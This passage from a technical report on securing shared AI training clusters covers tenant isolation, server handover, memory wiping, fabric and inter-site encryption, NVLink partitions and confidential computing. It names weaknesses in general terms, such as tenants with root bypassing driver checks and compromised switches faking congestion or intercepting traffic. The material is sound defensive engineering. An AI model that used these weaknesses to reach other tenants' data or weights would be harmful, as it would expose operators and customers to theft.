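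### What survives if a tenant gains root

Many tenants have root without breaking in, because cloud providers give it to customers who rent whole servers. The separation then depends on whether the tenant can change the device that enforces the separation.

| Where the check runs | If the tenant has root on the server | What the operator still has to protect |
|---|---|---|
| The server's operating system | The tenant can change or remove the check | The server has to stay out of the tenant's control |
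| The network card | The check holds if the card accepts only signed firmware and the tenant can't change its protected settings | The firmware and management keys |
| A DPU | The check holds if the server can't administer the DPU | The DPU's software and management port, and any traffic that bypasses it |
| The switch | The check holds | The switch's software and settings; tenants who share a port need another check |

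Friese and colleagues' namespace check runs in the server's operating system. It works against a tenant who has root only inside a container, but a tenant with root on the server itself could change the driver. The switches would then be the only defence left, and they would work only if the operator had limited each card to the virtual networks it needs. This is a practical concern on Isambard-AI, where containers that use Slingshot run with broad privileges over the server. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that these privileges undermine the intended isolation.

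A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, so the operator can use it to enforce rules that the server doesn't control. The DPU can hold the routing tables instead of the leaf switch, and Nvidia notes that the operator then doesn't have to reconfigure the switches for each tenant. It can also block tenants' traffic to the management network.

The protection depends on the DPU's mode. According to Netris, Nvidia's BlueField DPU can run as an ordinary network card, which provides no separate enforcement. It can also control the traffic itself, and a stricter "zero-trust" version of that mode prevents the server's administrator from managing the DPU through the server. Only the zero-trust mode is suitable for tenants with root access.

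A DPU protects only the traffic it controls. In most clusters so far, that has been traffic on the front-end network, while the training fabric uses separate network cards that the server configures. In January 2026, Nvidia announced BlueField Astra, a design that connects the DPU directly to the training-fabric cards in its Vera Rubin servers. The operator sets the rules through the DPU, and the cards enforce them without sending the training data through the DPU. This could close an important gap, but Nvidia's description includes no speed measurements or tests against attacks.

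When tenants rent whole servers, enforcing separation in the switch is the simplest strong option. A second check in the network card or DPU guards against mistakes in the switch settings. An operator who must choose between buying DPUs for an existing training fabric and configuring its switches properly should start with the switches.

### Whole servers or single accelerators

Juniper describes two ways to divide a cluster. With server isolation, each tenant gets whole servers. With GPU isolation, the accelerators in one server can belong to different tenants. The network can support both because each accelerator usually has its own network card and switch port, so a leaf switch can put the cards of one server in different tenants' routing tables.

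The switch cannot control what happens inside the server, where the tenants still share a main processor, memory and internal connections. Operators have to separate the tenants with virtual machines and also divide the scale-up links. Nvidia's *Workload Isolation* describes sharing a server this way as inherently less secure than having one tenant per server, and recommends giving each tenant whole servers where possible. It also warns that containers may separate users less reliably than virtual machines.

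Allocating whole servers to each job wastes little capacity in large training runs. With eight accelerators per server, a job that needs 100 accelerators takes up 13 servers and leaves four accelerators idle, or 3.8%, while a job that needs 1,024 leaves none idle. But a job that needs only one accelerator leaves seven idle. It makes sense to keep a few shared servers for such small jobs, preferably without access to the main training fabric.

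### Moving 64 servers between tenants

Suppose two companies each rent half of the reference cluster. Tenant A trains 64 copies of its trillion-parameter model on its 1,024 servers. It then gives up 64 servers, which the operator assigns to tenant B. Those servers contain 512 accelerators and 512 training-fabric cards. In Juniper's largest design, 64 servers share eight leaf switches, each connected to 64 of the cards.

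| What changes | Remove from tenant A | Add for tenant B | If someone misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | End A's processes and remove the servers from its pool | Add the servers to B's pool | A's programs may keep running, or B's jobs never use the servers |
| Training fabric | Remove all 512 cards from A's partition or routing table, in the switches as well as the cards | Add them to B's | B can send packets to A's servers, or B's job hangs when it starts |
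| Scale-up links | Remove the accelerators from any partition that spans several servers | Add them to B's partition | Accelerators of different tenants may stay connected |
| Front-end network | Withdraw addresses, routes and access rules | Assign new ones | A can still log in, or B can reach A's private services |
| Storage network | Disconnect A's file systems and withdraw routes and credentials | Grant access to B's storage | B may read or change A's datasets and checkpoints |
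| Management network | End A's console access and change the BMC passwords | Give B only the access it needs | A can restart B's servers or change what they load |
| Accelerator memory | Overwrite it and reset the accelerators | Check the result before release | B may recover parts of A's model |
| Main memory and local drives | Erase both | Install a clean system image | B may find A's data, passwords or keys |
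| Firmware and card settings | Restore approved versions and clear stored keys | Verify what the server loads | A's malicious code may survive the move |
| Monitoring | Close A's access to logs from the servers | Assign new records and alarms to B | A can observe B's activity, or alarms reach the wrong team |

The order matters because the networks don't all update at the same speed, which Netris warns can leave short periods of incomplete isolation. The operator should first remove the servers from everything belonging to A and confirm the removal on every network. It can then clean them, check them, and connect them to B. In the meantime, the servers need a quarantine network that reaches only the operator's provisioning systems.

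Nvidia's infrastructure controller, software that assigns servers to tenants, follows a similar order. According to Nvidia's *Network Isolation*, the controller moves a released server to an administrative network and waits until every fabric confirms the removal. If the controller can't determine how a server should be configured, it keeps that server off the tenants' networks.

According to Nvidia's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions*, the controller compares the training fabric's actual partition memberships with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default and corrects any differences. It checks again about a second after a change. A released server may therefore remain in A's partition for about a minute, or longer if the fabric's management software is unreachable. The controller doesn't reassign the server until the old membership is gone.

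Partition keys can also run out. Nvidia's example configuration reserves 512 keys, far fewer than InfiniBand allows, and the controller can't assign a key automatically once all are in use. Operators can add keys later but can't safely remove them while tenants are active. Nvidia advises operators to reserve enough keys at the start to allow for growth.

### Clearing accelerator memory

Failing to clear accelerator memory would be especially serious in this example. Each copy of A's model occupies 16 servers, so the 64 released servers would still hold four complete copies of the weights. B might recover them without accessing A's storage or sending a packet to A's remaining servers.

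Overwriting the memory of an accelerator with 80 GB takes about 27 milliseconds at 3 TB per second, and all 512 accelerators can do it at once. The cleaning program also has to reach memory that the driver normally reserves, so a full reset should follow. A server restart alone isn't sufficient evidence, because the accelerators may stay powered while the operating system restarts.

Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how its controller erases local drives, prepares main memory for clearing, removes InfiniBand memberships and checks the server before reuse. It doesn't list a separate step for clearing accelerator memory, although Nvidia's broader advice is to wipe memory between tenants. Operators who use the controller should find out whether another part of their system clears accelerator memory. They should also test that it does, for instance by writing a known pattern there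 before the handover and searching for it afterwards.

The controller also doesn't verify that main memory has been cleared. It only checks that a firmware setting requesting an overwrite at restart is on. Nvidia allows for a stricter procedure in which the operator disconnects the server's power completely, which may be worthwhile when the previous tenant trained a valuable model.

If the whole clean-up takes 30 minutes, the 512 accelerators lose 256 accelerator-hours. If both tenants' jobs have to stop and restart to change size, and each takes 10 minutes, the cluster loses about 2,731 accelerator-hours. Avoiding those restarts would therefore save much more than skipping the clean-up. Operators can avoid much of the loss by moving servers when a job has stopped anyway, or by using software that adds and removes copies of the model while the others keep training.

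Before releasing the servers, the operator should check that a program on each moved server can reach B's servers but not A's. The test has to use both RDMA and ordinary network traffic, since the two can follow different rules. Afterwards, the operator can monitor for cards that appear in unexpected partitions or are missing from the right ones.

### Congestion between tenants

A partition determines who can communicate, but it doesn't reserve bandwidth. Tenants in separate partitions may still share switches and the links between them, so one tenant's traffic can delay another's even though neither can read the other's data.

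The delay can spread beyond the busy link. RDMA over Ethernet usually depends on priority flow control, which prevents packet loss by signalling a neighbouring switch or card to pause sending when a buffer is nearly full. The neighbour's buffers may then fill too, and it has to pause the devices behind it. Traffic to an uncongested part of the network can get stuck in the same queue. InfiniBand lets a device send only when the next one has buffer space, which can have a similar effect.

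Even a network with enough total bandwidth can have busy links. Suppose a leaf switch sends 64 equally large flows over 64 links to the spines and chooses a link for each at random. The chance that a particular flow shares its link with at least one other is

1 − (63/64)⁶³ ≈ 63%

If two flows at full speed share a link equally, each gets half the bandwidth. One such link in a gradient-exchange ring would double the exchange time from 0.62 to 1.24 seconds, because the ring can't go faster than its slowest link. With a 10-second step and no further overlap, training would take 6.2% longer. Switches that distribute individual packets over several links can avoid much of this slowdown, but they can't avoid congestion when many senders transmit to the same receiver.

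Placing tenants carefully is the most direct remedy. In Juniper's design, accelerators with the same position in their servers connect to the same leaf switch, so much of their traffic can stay on that switch. If a tenant gets all 64 servers on a group of eight leaf switches, its local traffic doesn't compete with other tenants' traffic. Servers scattered across groups have to communicate through the spine switches, which adds latency and possibly congestion. The same applies when choosing which 64 servers to move from A to B.

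Traffic between groups still shares the spines. Juniper's test network has twice as much bandwidth between leaf and spine switches as its servers can use, which reduces the risk of congestion but is expensive in a large cluster. Operators can also put different kinds of traffic in separate queues, but Ethernet's flow control distinguishes only eight priorities, so a cluster with dozens of tenants can't give each its own. Dedicating spine switches to one tenant provides stronger separation, but their capacity sits idle when that tenant doesn't need it.

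Shared control services also need limits. On an InfiniBand fabric, a tenant might flood the subnet manager with requests and delay changes for everyone. Oracle limits the rate of management packets from each server and in total. This protects the subnet manager but does not reduce congestion in the training traffic.

The two Slingshot projects show that isolation adds little or no delay between two servers, but they don't show whether one tenant's traffic slows another tenant's work. To test that, an operator can run one tenant's training job while the other tenant's servers are idle, then repeat it while those servers exchange as much data as possible with each other. The switches should drop all traffic between the tenants in both runs. Any increase in the first tenant's step times, especially the slowest ones, comes from congestion that the partition doesn't prevent.

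## Encrypting traffic between servers and between sites

A partition works only while every switch follows its tables, and it does not protect data on the cables, where gradients and activations usually travel unencrypted. A compromised switch can copy packets to another port or change gradients in transit. A wrong entry in a routing table can send one company's activations to another company's server, where a tenant with root access could record them.

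Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading packet contents. It doesn't protect against a compromised server in the training job, because that server needs the keys to take part. Packet sizes, timing and some addresses also remain visible, and an attacker who controls a switch or cable can still delay or drop traffic.

RDMA has no built-in encryption, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026). Operators have to add it in the network card, in the switches or in a new protocol that replaces ordinary RDMA.

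### MACsec, IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet

The four main methods can all use the same cipher, AES-GCM. It encrypts the data with a secret key and computes a 16-byte tag from the result. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the tags differ, so nobody without the key can change a packet unnoticed.

MACsec (media access control security) encrypts each Ethernet link separately. The devices at the two ends agree on keys through a companion protocol, described with MACsec in *Ultra-Low Latency (ULL) Networks* (2018), a survey of network standards. A switch decrypts each packet on arrival, looks up its destination and encrypts it again for the next link. This protects against a tap on the cable, but not against a compromised switch, which handles the unencrypted data, or a routing mistake, which causes the switch to encrypt the packet for the wrong recipient.

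IPsec (Internet Protocol Security) can encrypt traffic from one server to another. For RDMA, the network card has to do the encryption because the operating system never handles the packets. Switches can read the addresses they need for forwarding but not the packets' contents. IPsec in its basic form also hides the port numbers that many switches use to spread traffic over several links. All traffic between two cards may then take the same path, which makes congestion more likely.

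Google developed PSP (a recursive acronym for PSP Security Protocol) after finding IPsec unsuitable for its data centres. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh explain in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* that Google wanted a separate key for every connection. PSP puts the encrypted packet inside a new UDP packet, whose port numbers remain readable. The operator can also leave part of the original header readable but protected against changes, so that network staff can tell which application sent the traffic. Google uses PSP within and between its data centres, and keeps IPsec for links to other companies' equipment.

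Turning on PSP may still leave the training fabric unencrypted. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* notes that Linux currently supports PSP only for TCP connections. Nvidia's *DOCA SDK Documentation* describes a program in which network hardware decrypts PSP packets, removes the outer wrapper, and counts and drops packets that fail the check. The operator has to confirm that the fabric's RDMA packets pass through such a program.

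Ultra Ethernet replaces the RDMA protocol. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which has more than 100 member companies, designed it for AI and scientific computing. The latest update listed in the consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) is from July 2026. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes an optional security layer that encrypts traffic between cards and treats the switches as untrusted. A management server gives a shared key to a group of cards, called a secure domain.

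Ultra Ethernet switches may need to mark packets to report congestion, or cut off the payload of a packet they would otherwise drop. The security layer leaves these changes unauthenticated so that the switches can make them without a key. A compromised switch can therefore fake congestion and slow a job down, even though it can't read or alter the gradients.

| Method | Where it encrypts | Who holds the keys | Where unencrypted data remains |
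|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | On each Ethernet link | The devices at the two ends of the link | Both servers and every switch on the path |
| IPsec in the card | From card to card | Both cards, and usually the software that sets them up | Both servers |
| PSP | From card to card | The receiving card can recompute its keys; the sender stores its own | Both servers |
| Ultra Ethernet | From card to card | Every card in the secure domain, and the management server | Both servers; other domain members could decrypt a copied packet |

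None of these methods protects data between the network card and the accelerator inside a server, which requires separate encryption of the PCIe connection. They also don't encrypt native InfiniBand traffic, which doesn't use Ethernet or IP packets.

### Extra bytes in each packet

Encryption adds a tag to each packet, along with fields that identify the key and the packet's place in the sequence. The effect on bandwidth depends on how much data the packet contains. Bångsbo and colleagues count 58 bytes of headers and checksums in an ordinary RDMA packet over Ethernet, so a packet with 4,096 bytes of data totals 4,154 bytes.

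| Format | Extra bytes | Bandwidth lost with 4,096 bytes of data |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 24, or 32 with a sender identifier | 0.6–0.8% |
| IPsec, keeping the original IP header | 36 | 0.9% |
| IPsec, with a second IP header | 56 | 1.3% |
| PSP | 40 | 1.0% |
| Ultra Ethernet | About 28–32 | 0.7–0.8% |

The Linux kernel source code defines a 16-byte header and a 16-byte trailer for PSP, and the new UDP header adds 8 bytes. The IPsec figure consists of 8 bytes to identify the key and packet, 8 bytes for the cipher's starting value, a 16-byte tag, 2 trailer bytes and 2 bytes of padding. A draft from the IETF (2024), which sets internet standards, would rearrange the IPsec fields and remove the trailer. Ultra Ethernet's counter and tag take up 24 bytes, and the remaining bytes identify the domain and sender.

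In a training step with 8 seconds of computation and 4 seconds of communication, half of which overlaps with the computation, losing 1% of the bandwidth makes the step about 0.4% longer. This adds around eight hours to a 90-day run. For a job that sends full packets, the slowdown can't exceed about 1%, even if communication lasts for the whole step. Short packets lose more bandwidth, and PSP's 40 extra bytes reduce it by 11% when a packet carries 256 bytes of data.

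The longer packets can also exceed a switch's size limit. If the limit is 4,160 bytes, an ordinary RDMA packet fits but an encrypted one doesn't. The amount of data in a full RDMA packet must be a power of two, so the cards would have to drop to 2,048 bytes per packet. With PSP, the loss would then be 3.2% instead of 1%, and the cards would have to process twice as many packets. Operators can avoid this by raising the limit on every switch before they turn on encryption.

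### Keys for thousands of network cards

If each pair of cards shares a key, the number of keys grows with the square of the number of cards. For N cards, there are

N(N−1)/2

pairs, or 134 million for the reference cluster's 16,384 cards. Each card would need keys for 16,383 others. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh assume 256 bytes of stored information for each direction of a connection. At that size, one connection to every other card would take up 8.4 MB, four times the internal cache of Nvidia's ConnectX-6. Google wanted to support 10 million connections, which would have taken 5 GB.

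Training jobs usually need far fewer connections than this. In the ring that sums gradients, each card exchanges data with only two neighbours. Moving activations between layers adds a few more connections, and a mixture-of-experts model may add dozens. Google also had to handle up to 100,000 new connections per second, whereas a training job opens most of its connections at the start. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* argues that MACsec and IPsec are cryptographically strong but weren't designed for networks of this scale. That is a good reason to check the size of a card's key table, but it doesn't rule out IPsec for a job with a fixed, fairly simple communication pattern.

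MACsec avoids the problem because each device needs keys only for its own cables. If the reference cluster's fabric has three tiers of switches and full bandwidth between them, it has 49,152 links. A 64-port switch needs keys for at most 64 of them, however many servers the cluster has.

PSP reduces what the receiver has to store by deriving keys when it needs them. Each card has a random device key that never leaves it. When a program opens a connection, the card combines the device key with an identifier to produce a key for that connection, and the program passes this key to the sender over a secure channel. Every packet includes the identifier, so the receiving card can compute the key again when the packet arrives. The memory it needs therefore doesn't grow with the number of connections. The sender still has to store its keys, but can keep them in the server's main memory. At 32 bytes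 each, 16,383 keys take up only 524 KB.

According to the Linux documentation, operators usually replace the device key daily. The card keeps the previous key for one more period, and programs have to reconnect before the next replacement. A training run lasting several months would therefore have to reconnect every day. If reconnecting took 17 seconds, as opening connections did on 16,000 accelerators at Meta, it would take up about 0.02% of the run. A job that missed the deadline could stop entirely, which would take much longer to fix.

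Ultra Ethernet's simplest option is to give the whole secure domain one key. This replaces the 134 million pairwise keys but lets any member read or forge the others' traffic. To exclude a compromised server, the management server has to send a new key to every remaining member. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* says several jobs can share a domain, but giving each job its own domain is safer because an intruder in one job then can't decrypt another's traffic.

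A shared key also reaches its safe limit quickly. AES-GCM becomes less secure as more packets use the same key, and the Ultra Ethernet design sets a limit of 2²⁷ to 2³⁴·⁵ packets (about 134 million to 24 billion), depending on the security assumptions. In the reference cluster's gradient exchange, each card sends 31 GB, or about 7.6 million packets. All 16,384 cards together send 124 billion packets per step, so a single shared key would exceed even the higher limit within the first fifth of the exchange.

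The design offers a better option for large jobs, in which each sender derives its own key from the domain key and the sender's address. At one gradient exchange every 10 seconds, each key would last nearly nine hours under the higher limit and about three minutes under the lower one. The cards can derive replacements from the packet counter without contacting the management server. This prevents keys from being overused but doesn't protect members from one another, since anyone with the domain key can derive every sender's key.

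An encrypted Ultra Ethernet connection also has to close and reopen after two billion packets, so that an attacker can't record valid packets and send them again. Reopening takes at most one extra round trip between the cards, which is negligible for a connection that has just sent about 8 TB.

### Switches that sum gradients

Some switches can add together the gradients passing through them, a feature Nvidia sells as SHARP. Each card sends its slice once, and the switches combine the slices and send back the total. In a ring, each card sends almost twice as much data, so the switches can cut the reference cluster's gradient exchange from 0.62 seconds to about 0.31.

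Encryption from card to card prevents the switches from summing gradients. The switches can't read the gradients, adding two encrypted numbers doesn't produce the encrypted sum, and any change to a packet invalidates its authentication tag. If the job has to return to ring all-reduce and none of the extra time overlaps with computation, a 10-second step takes 3.1% longer, about eight times the slowdown caused by the bytes that encryption adds.

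The loss is smaller if the training software runs the two halves of the exchange separately, as it did in the large job that *NIXT* recorded. Each card has to send its whole slice in the first half and receive the whole slice in the second, whether or not the switches do the adding, so each half takes about as long either way. The switches save much more time when the two halves run together. They also save time on small messages because data passes through a few switches instead of 127 other accelerators.

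With MACsec, the switches can still sum gradients because they decrypt every packet. An operator could also give the switches the card-to-card keys, but both approaches require trusting the switches. In principle, the accelerators could add random numbers to their gradients that cancel out in the total, so that the switches could read only the sum. This works well for whole numbers but not for the rounded decimal numbers that training normally uses, and it wouldn't detect a switch that returned a false total.

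The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification Update* includes both in-network collective operations and security among its planned features. Buyers should ask whether a product supports both at once and, if so, which devices hold the keys. They can use MACsec and keep the faster in-network summing if their main concern is tapped cables, but should give up in-network summing if they are worried about compromised switches.

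### Measured encryption speeds

No published test appears to compare a large training run with fabric encryption on and off. The 0.4% slowdown calculated above is a best case that assumes the cards can encrypt as fast as they can send.

A card that can't encrypt at full speed slows training much more. If its encryption circuits handle only 200 of its 400 Gb/s, communication in the example step doubles from 4 seconds to 8, and the step takes 14 seconds instead of 10, assuming the overlap stays the same. At 25 Gb/s, the step would take 70 seconds.

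The closest research result comes from *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which describes an RDMA design for programmable network cards with 100 Gb/s links. AES encryption in the card's data path had much higher throughput and lower latency than encryption on a server's AMD EPYC 7302P processor with Mellanox ConnectX-5 cards. The paper also notes that recent work on secure RDMA protocols had reached only 25 Gb/s. These results are a strong reason to avoid encrypting RDMA traffic in software, but they don't show how collective operations behave when thousands of cards encrypt at once.

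Bångsbo and colleagues tried encrypting RDMA packets in the switch so the servers wouldn't need special cards. They used an Intel Tofino switch and two servers with 40 Gb/s ConnectX-3 cards. Without encryption, RDMA writes reached 37.2 Gb/s. With encryption, the switch sustained 0.37 Gb/s for 16-byte packets and 1.9 Gb/s for 128-byte packets. At 1.9 Gb/s, one of the reference cluster's 122 MB gradient pieces would take half a second to send instead of 2.4 milliseconds.

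The switch was slow because it has no encryption circuits and had to pass each packet through its processing pipeline ten times for every 16 bytes of data. A 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560 passes. With 256-byte payloads, the switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 Gb/s. The prototype also used a simple form of AES that turns identical blocks into identical encrypted blocks, so a long run of zeros would be easy to recognise. It didn't try to detect altered or repeated packets. The system is far too slow and weak for a training fabric, although Bångsbo and colleagues consider it viable for production.

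Google's experience with ordinary server traffic is more encouraging. Software encryption used about 0.7% of the company's processing power, and moving the work to network cards with PSP saved 0.5% by 2022. The cards carried heavy traffic over many different connections, which suggests that hardware encryption can be reliable at scale. A training fabric would still need its own test because one slow card can delay the whole job.

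### Private networks or encryption

In the public draft of NIST SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) left the usual encryption rules for external connections unchanged. For connections inside a supercomputer, they wrote that encryption "may not be practical at this time" and suggested using private, non-routable networks instead, which outside machines can't send packets to. They added that better hardware and software might make internal encryption feasible later.

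The opposing argument assumes that an intruder is already inside. Guo and Tomlinson make it in their newer draft on AI data centres, with the same lead author. They warn that firewalls and private connections often fail against insiders, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. They list end-to-end encryption among the protections for sensitive training data covered by privacy or government security rules, but they don't require it for the training fabric or estimate how much it would slow training.

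Both arguments are partly right, because intruders can be in different places:

| Attack | Private, non-routable network | MACsec | Encryption from card to card |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends packets from the internet | Blocks them | Doesn't block them if a gateway forwards them | The receiving card rejects them |
| Someone taps a cable | No protection | Keeps the data secret | Keeps the data secret |
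| A compromised switch copies or alters gradients | No protection | No protection | Prevents reading and detects changes |
| A switch sends packets to the wrong tenant | No protection | No protection | The tenant can't read them without the key |
| A compromised server belongs to the job | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Relying on a private network instead of encryption is reasonable for a cluster with one owner, in one guarded building, with older cards that can't encrypt at full speed. An outsider can't reach the fabric, and someone who can install a tap inside the building may have easier ways to steal the model. This is harder to justify when several tenants share the switches, because one configuration error can then send a tenant's data to a competitor.

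Encryption doesn't always help against an intruder who is already inside the network. An intruder who controls one of the job's servers can read its data before the card encrypts it, and can send false gradients with valid tags. An attacker who takes over the system that distributes keys may be able to decrypt everything. Encryption also hides the traffic's contents from the operator's monitoring equipment.

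Whether encryption is practical now depends more on the network cards and key management than on the extra bytes. One extra stop a day, perhaps because of an expired certificate, would waste more than twice as much time as the extra bytes. An operator whose cards can encrypt at full speed should first test encryption on a smaller job, replacing the keys several times while it runs. If the job runs reliably, there is little reason to leave a shared fabric unencrypted.

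### Training across several sites

The case for encryption is much stronger when data leaves the building. Developers spread a training run over several sites because one site may not have enough power or cooling for all the accelerators. The links between sites run through unguarded ground, which exposes them to the interception and impersonation that Guo and Tomlinson warn about.

A line encryptor is a dedicated device between a site's network and the outside fibre. It encrypts everything that leaves the site and decrypts what arrives. The two ends also authenticate each other, which stops an attacker from posing as one of the sites. Unlike encryption in the network cards, a line encryptor requires no change to the servers and still allows the switches inside each site to sum gradients.

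Suppose the reference cluster is split evenly between two sites. Each site first adds up its own gradients, and the sites then exchange the results. Each site has to send 2 TB per step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a 10 Tb/s connection. If a line encryptor handles 400 Gb/s, each end needs 25.

Encryptors add little to the delay of a long-distance link. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, whereas four encryptors that each added 10 microseconds would add only 0.04 milliseconds. Their capacity and reliability matter more. Too few encryptors on a link would slow every training step, and a failed one could interrupt the exchange of data between sites unless the operator had spares.

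### Two encryptors from different suppliers

The SL5 standard requires at least two line encryptors in series, from different suppliers, at each end of a connection between facilities. Thiergart and colleagues base this requirement on the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". The first device encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result. An attacker who finds a flaw in the outer device, or persuades its manufacturer to install a back door, still has to break the inner one.

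If an attacker had a 10% chance of breaking each of two devices and the chances were independent, the chance of breaking both would be 1%. In practice, the chances may not be independent, because the devices could contain the same chip or software library. One administrator with access to both could also undo the benefit entirely. Operators should therefore use separate suppliers, administrators and key systems.

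The rule doubles the number of encryptors in the two-site example from 50 to 100. If each fails once every five years on average, one will fail about every 18 days. Two layers of IPsec, each with its own IP header, would add 112 bytes to a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. The 1.6-second exchange would take about 0.04 seconds longer, which is at most 0.4% of a 10-second step. The equipment and its maintenance are likely to be a bigger burden than the lost bandwidth.

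The encryptors must also have at least Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 3 includes protection against physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues chose this level to go beyond what US government cloud rules require. They add that Type 1 encryptors, which the National Security Agency certifies, might be preferable, but a private company would need the government's cooperation to get them. A validated device has passed a defined set of tests, but a state may still have found a flaw in it that isn't publicly known.

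The current SL5 draft doesn't allow direct network connections between weight enclaves, the areas where unencrypted weights may be used, even with two encryptors. Encrypted links may connect other parts of the SL5 network. Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area within a facility needs a protected distribution system even if it is already encrypted. This system makes it hard to reach the cable unnoticed. Transfers between enclaves that exceed the limit on outgoing data have to travel on encrypted physical media.

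That would rule out the usual way of training across sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that some reinforcement learning runs could exchange gradients once a day on physical media. The main obstacle is the time between exchanges rather than the amount of data, since 2 TB fits on one drive. With 10-second steps, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges, while an ordinary run combines gradients after every step. Developers would need a training method that still works when the copies of the model diverge for a whole day.

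Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several validated encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link from a state. A state could record the encrypted traffic and wait for a way to break it. A full copy of the reference model's weights is small enough to store for years. A future quantum computer might break the methods that many systems use to agree on keys, but AES with 256-bit keys should resist it much better. Operators can therefore reduce this risk by using newer key-agreement methods or by delivering secret keys in person.

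A state may, however, find it easier to recruit an administrator, tamper with the encryptors before delivery or compromise a server at either site than to break the encryption. Some of these methods also work against a courier carrying a drive. Banning network links makes most sense for a developer that can tolerate infrequent exchanges and expects to be a top-priority target for a state. For other developers that need several sites, two independent encryptors are a strong defence against interception if the operator protects the keys and both endpoints.

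## Protecting links inside the server and the rack

Encryption between servers ends at the network card. From there, data reaches the accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its other components, and travels to other accelerators over the scale-up link. Unless the hardware encrypts these links, they carry weights and activations in readable form. NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link, can move 900 GB per second on an H100, counting both directions, nine times as much as a 400 Gb/s network card.

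Tapping these links in an ordinary server requires opening the case. In a rack-scale system, the links run through switches and cables that many servers share. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 accelerators across 18 servers in one rack, so the reference cluster would fill 228 racks. An intruder in one server may then have a fast route to the other 17 in its rack, bypassing every partition on the training fabric.

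### NVLink partitions

By default, all 72 accelerators in the rack can communicate with each other, according to Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. Administrators can separate tenants by dividing the rack into NVLink partitions. Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* gives the example of putting half the servers in one partition and half in another. Servers in different partitions can't open NVLink connections to one another, although they may still communicate over other networks.

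The software that controls the partitions runs on one of the rack's NVLink switches. Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning* divides the work between the operator, who sets up this controller, and the tenants, who can group their own accelerators without knowing how the rack is wired. An administrator can also change partitions by typing commands on the switch, so the operator has to protect the switch's login as well as the controller and the tenants' interface.

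The scheduler Slurm can add a second, weaker barrier between jobs that share a partition by giving each job its own channels for sharing accelerator memory between servers. The accelerator's driver enforces this separation, so a tenant with root on the server might be able to bypass it. Channels are suitable for teams that trust one another, and partitions for separate customers.

Nvidia's guides don't explain what an attacker could do after taking over the controller. Presumably the attacker could move their own accelerators into another tenant's partition. That would give them a path to the tenant's accelerators but might not expose any data, because the victim's driver still controls which memory it shares. Disrupting a job would be easier, since removing one accelerator from its partition could stop it. An attacker who controls the switches may not need to change the partitions. *Blueprint,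 Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of Nvidia's security design, warns that anyone who can intercept traffic there may be able to read or alter it.

Partitions should add little or no delay to traffic within them. They slow training mainly when a job is too large for its partition and has to send some of its NVLink traffic over the training fabric instead. Operators can avoid this by giving a large job whole racks.

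### How an accelerator joins a protected environment

Partitions work only if the operator's software is trustworthy. Confidential computing is designed to protect a job even when that software is hostile. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. Intel calls its version TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Nvidia's recent accelerators can join this protected environment. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the process roughly as follows:

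1. The accelerator starts up and accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware agree on a secret session key. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets both sides compute the same key without sending it.
3. For attestation, the accelerator signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with approved values.
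4. If the report passes, programs can run on the accelerator.
5. When the virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets, the hardware destroys the keys.

The signature in step 3 comes from a private key that Nvidia builds into each chip during manufacture. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company's verification service checks the accelerator's report together with one from the main processor before the job receives any secrets, such as checkpoint keys.

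The session key protects traffic between the processor and the accelerator with AES-GCM, the cipher also used for network encryption. The accelerator also restricts the BMC to basic information about the card's health. This closes one of the more worrying routes from the management network to the weights, although someone who controls the BMC can still turn the server off.

Confidential computing doesn't protect a job from its own code. A malicious library inside the virtual machine has the same access to the weights as the training program. The owner also has to trust the chip makers, who provide the keys and approved values that attestation depends on.

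Troubleshooting also becomes harder. Nvidia turns off the accelerator's performance counters in this mode because they could reveal what a job is doing, but engineers normally use those counters to find out why one server is slower than the rest. A development mode turns them back on, but it isn't suitable for a sensitive training run.

### Staging buffers and direct access

The accelerator can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so in the older method the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a staging buffer (or bounce buffer) in ordinary shared memory. The accelerator fetches the encrypted copy, decrypts it and checks that nobody has changed it. Data going the other way follows the same path in reverse. The host can see the buffer but not the contents of the messages in it.

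The extra copy is slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB per second between the processor and one B200 accelerator. A separate comparison found 3.5 GB per second to the accelerator with confidential computing and 51.6 GB per second without it. Each accelerator's encryption runs on a single processor core. Using more threads didn't help, and with 16 threads, transfers to the accelerator fell to 5.4 GB per second.

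At 10 GB per second, these transfers would not seriously delay checkpoints. If the reference cluster's accelerators each copy an equal share of the 14 TB checkpoint to their servers' memory, the copy takes about 85 milliseconds instead of 17. Restarting takes longer because every copy of the model must be reloaded. Each accelerator would receive about 109 GB, which takes 11 seconds instead of 2. With a failure every three hours, the extra 9 seconds per restart is less than 0.1% of the run.

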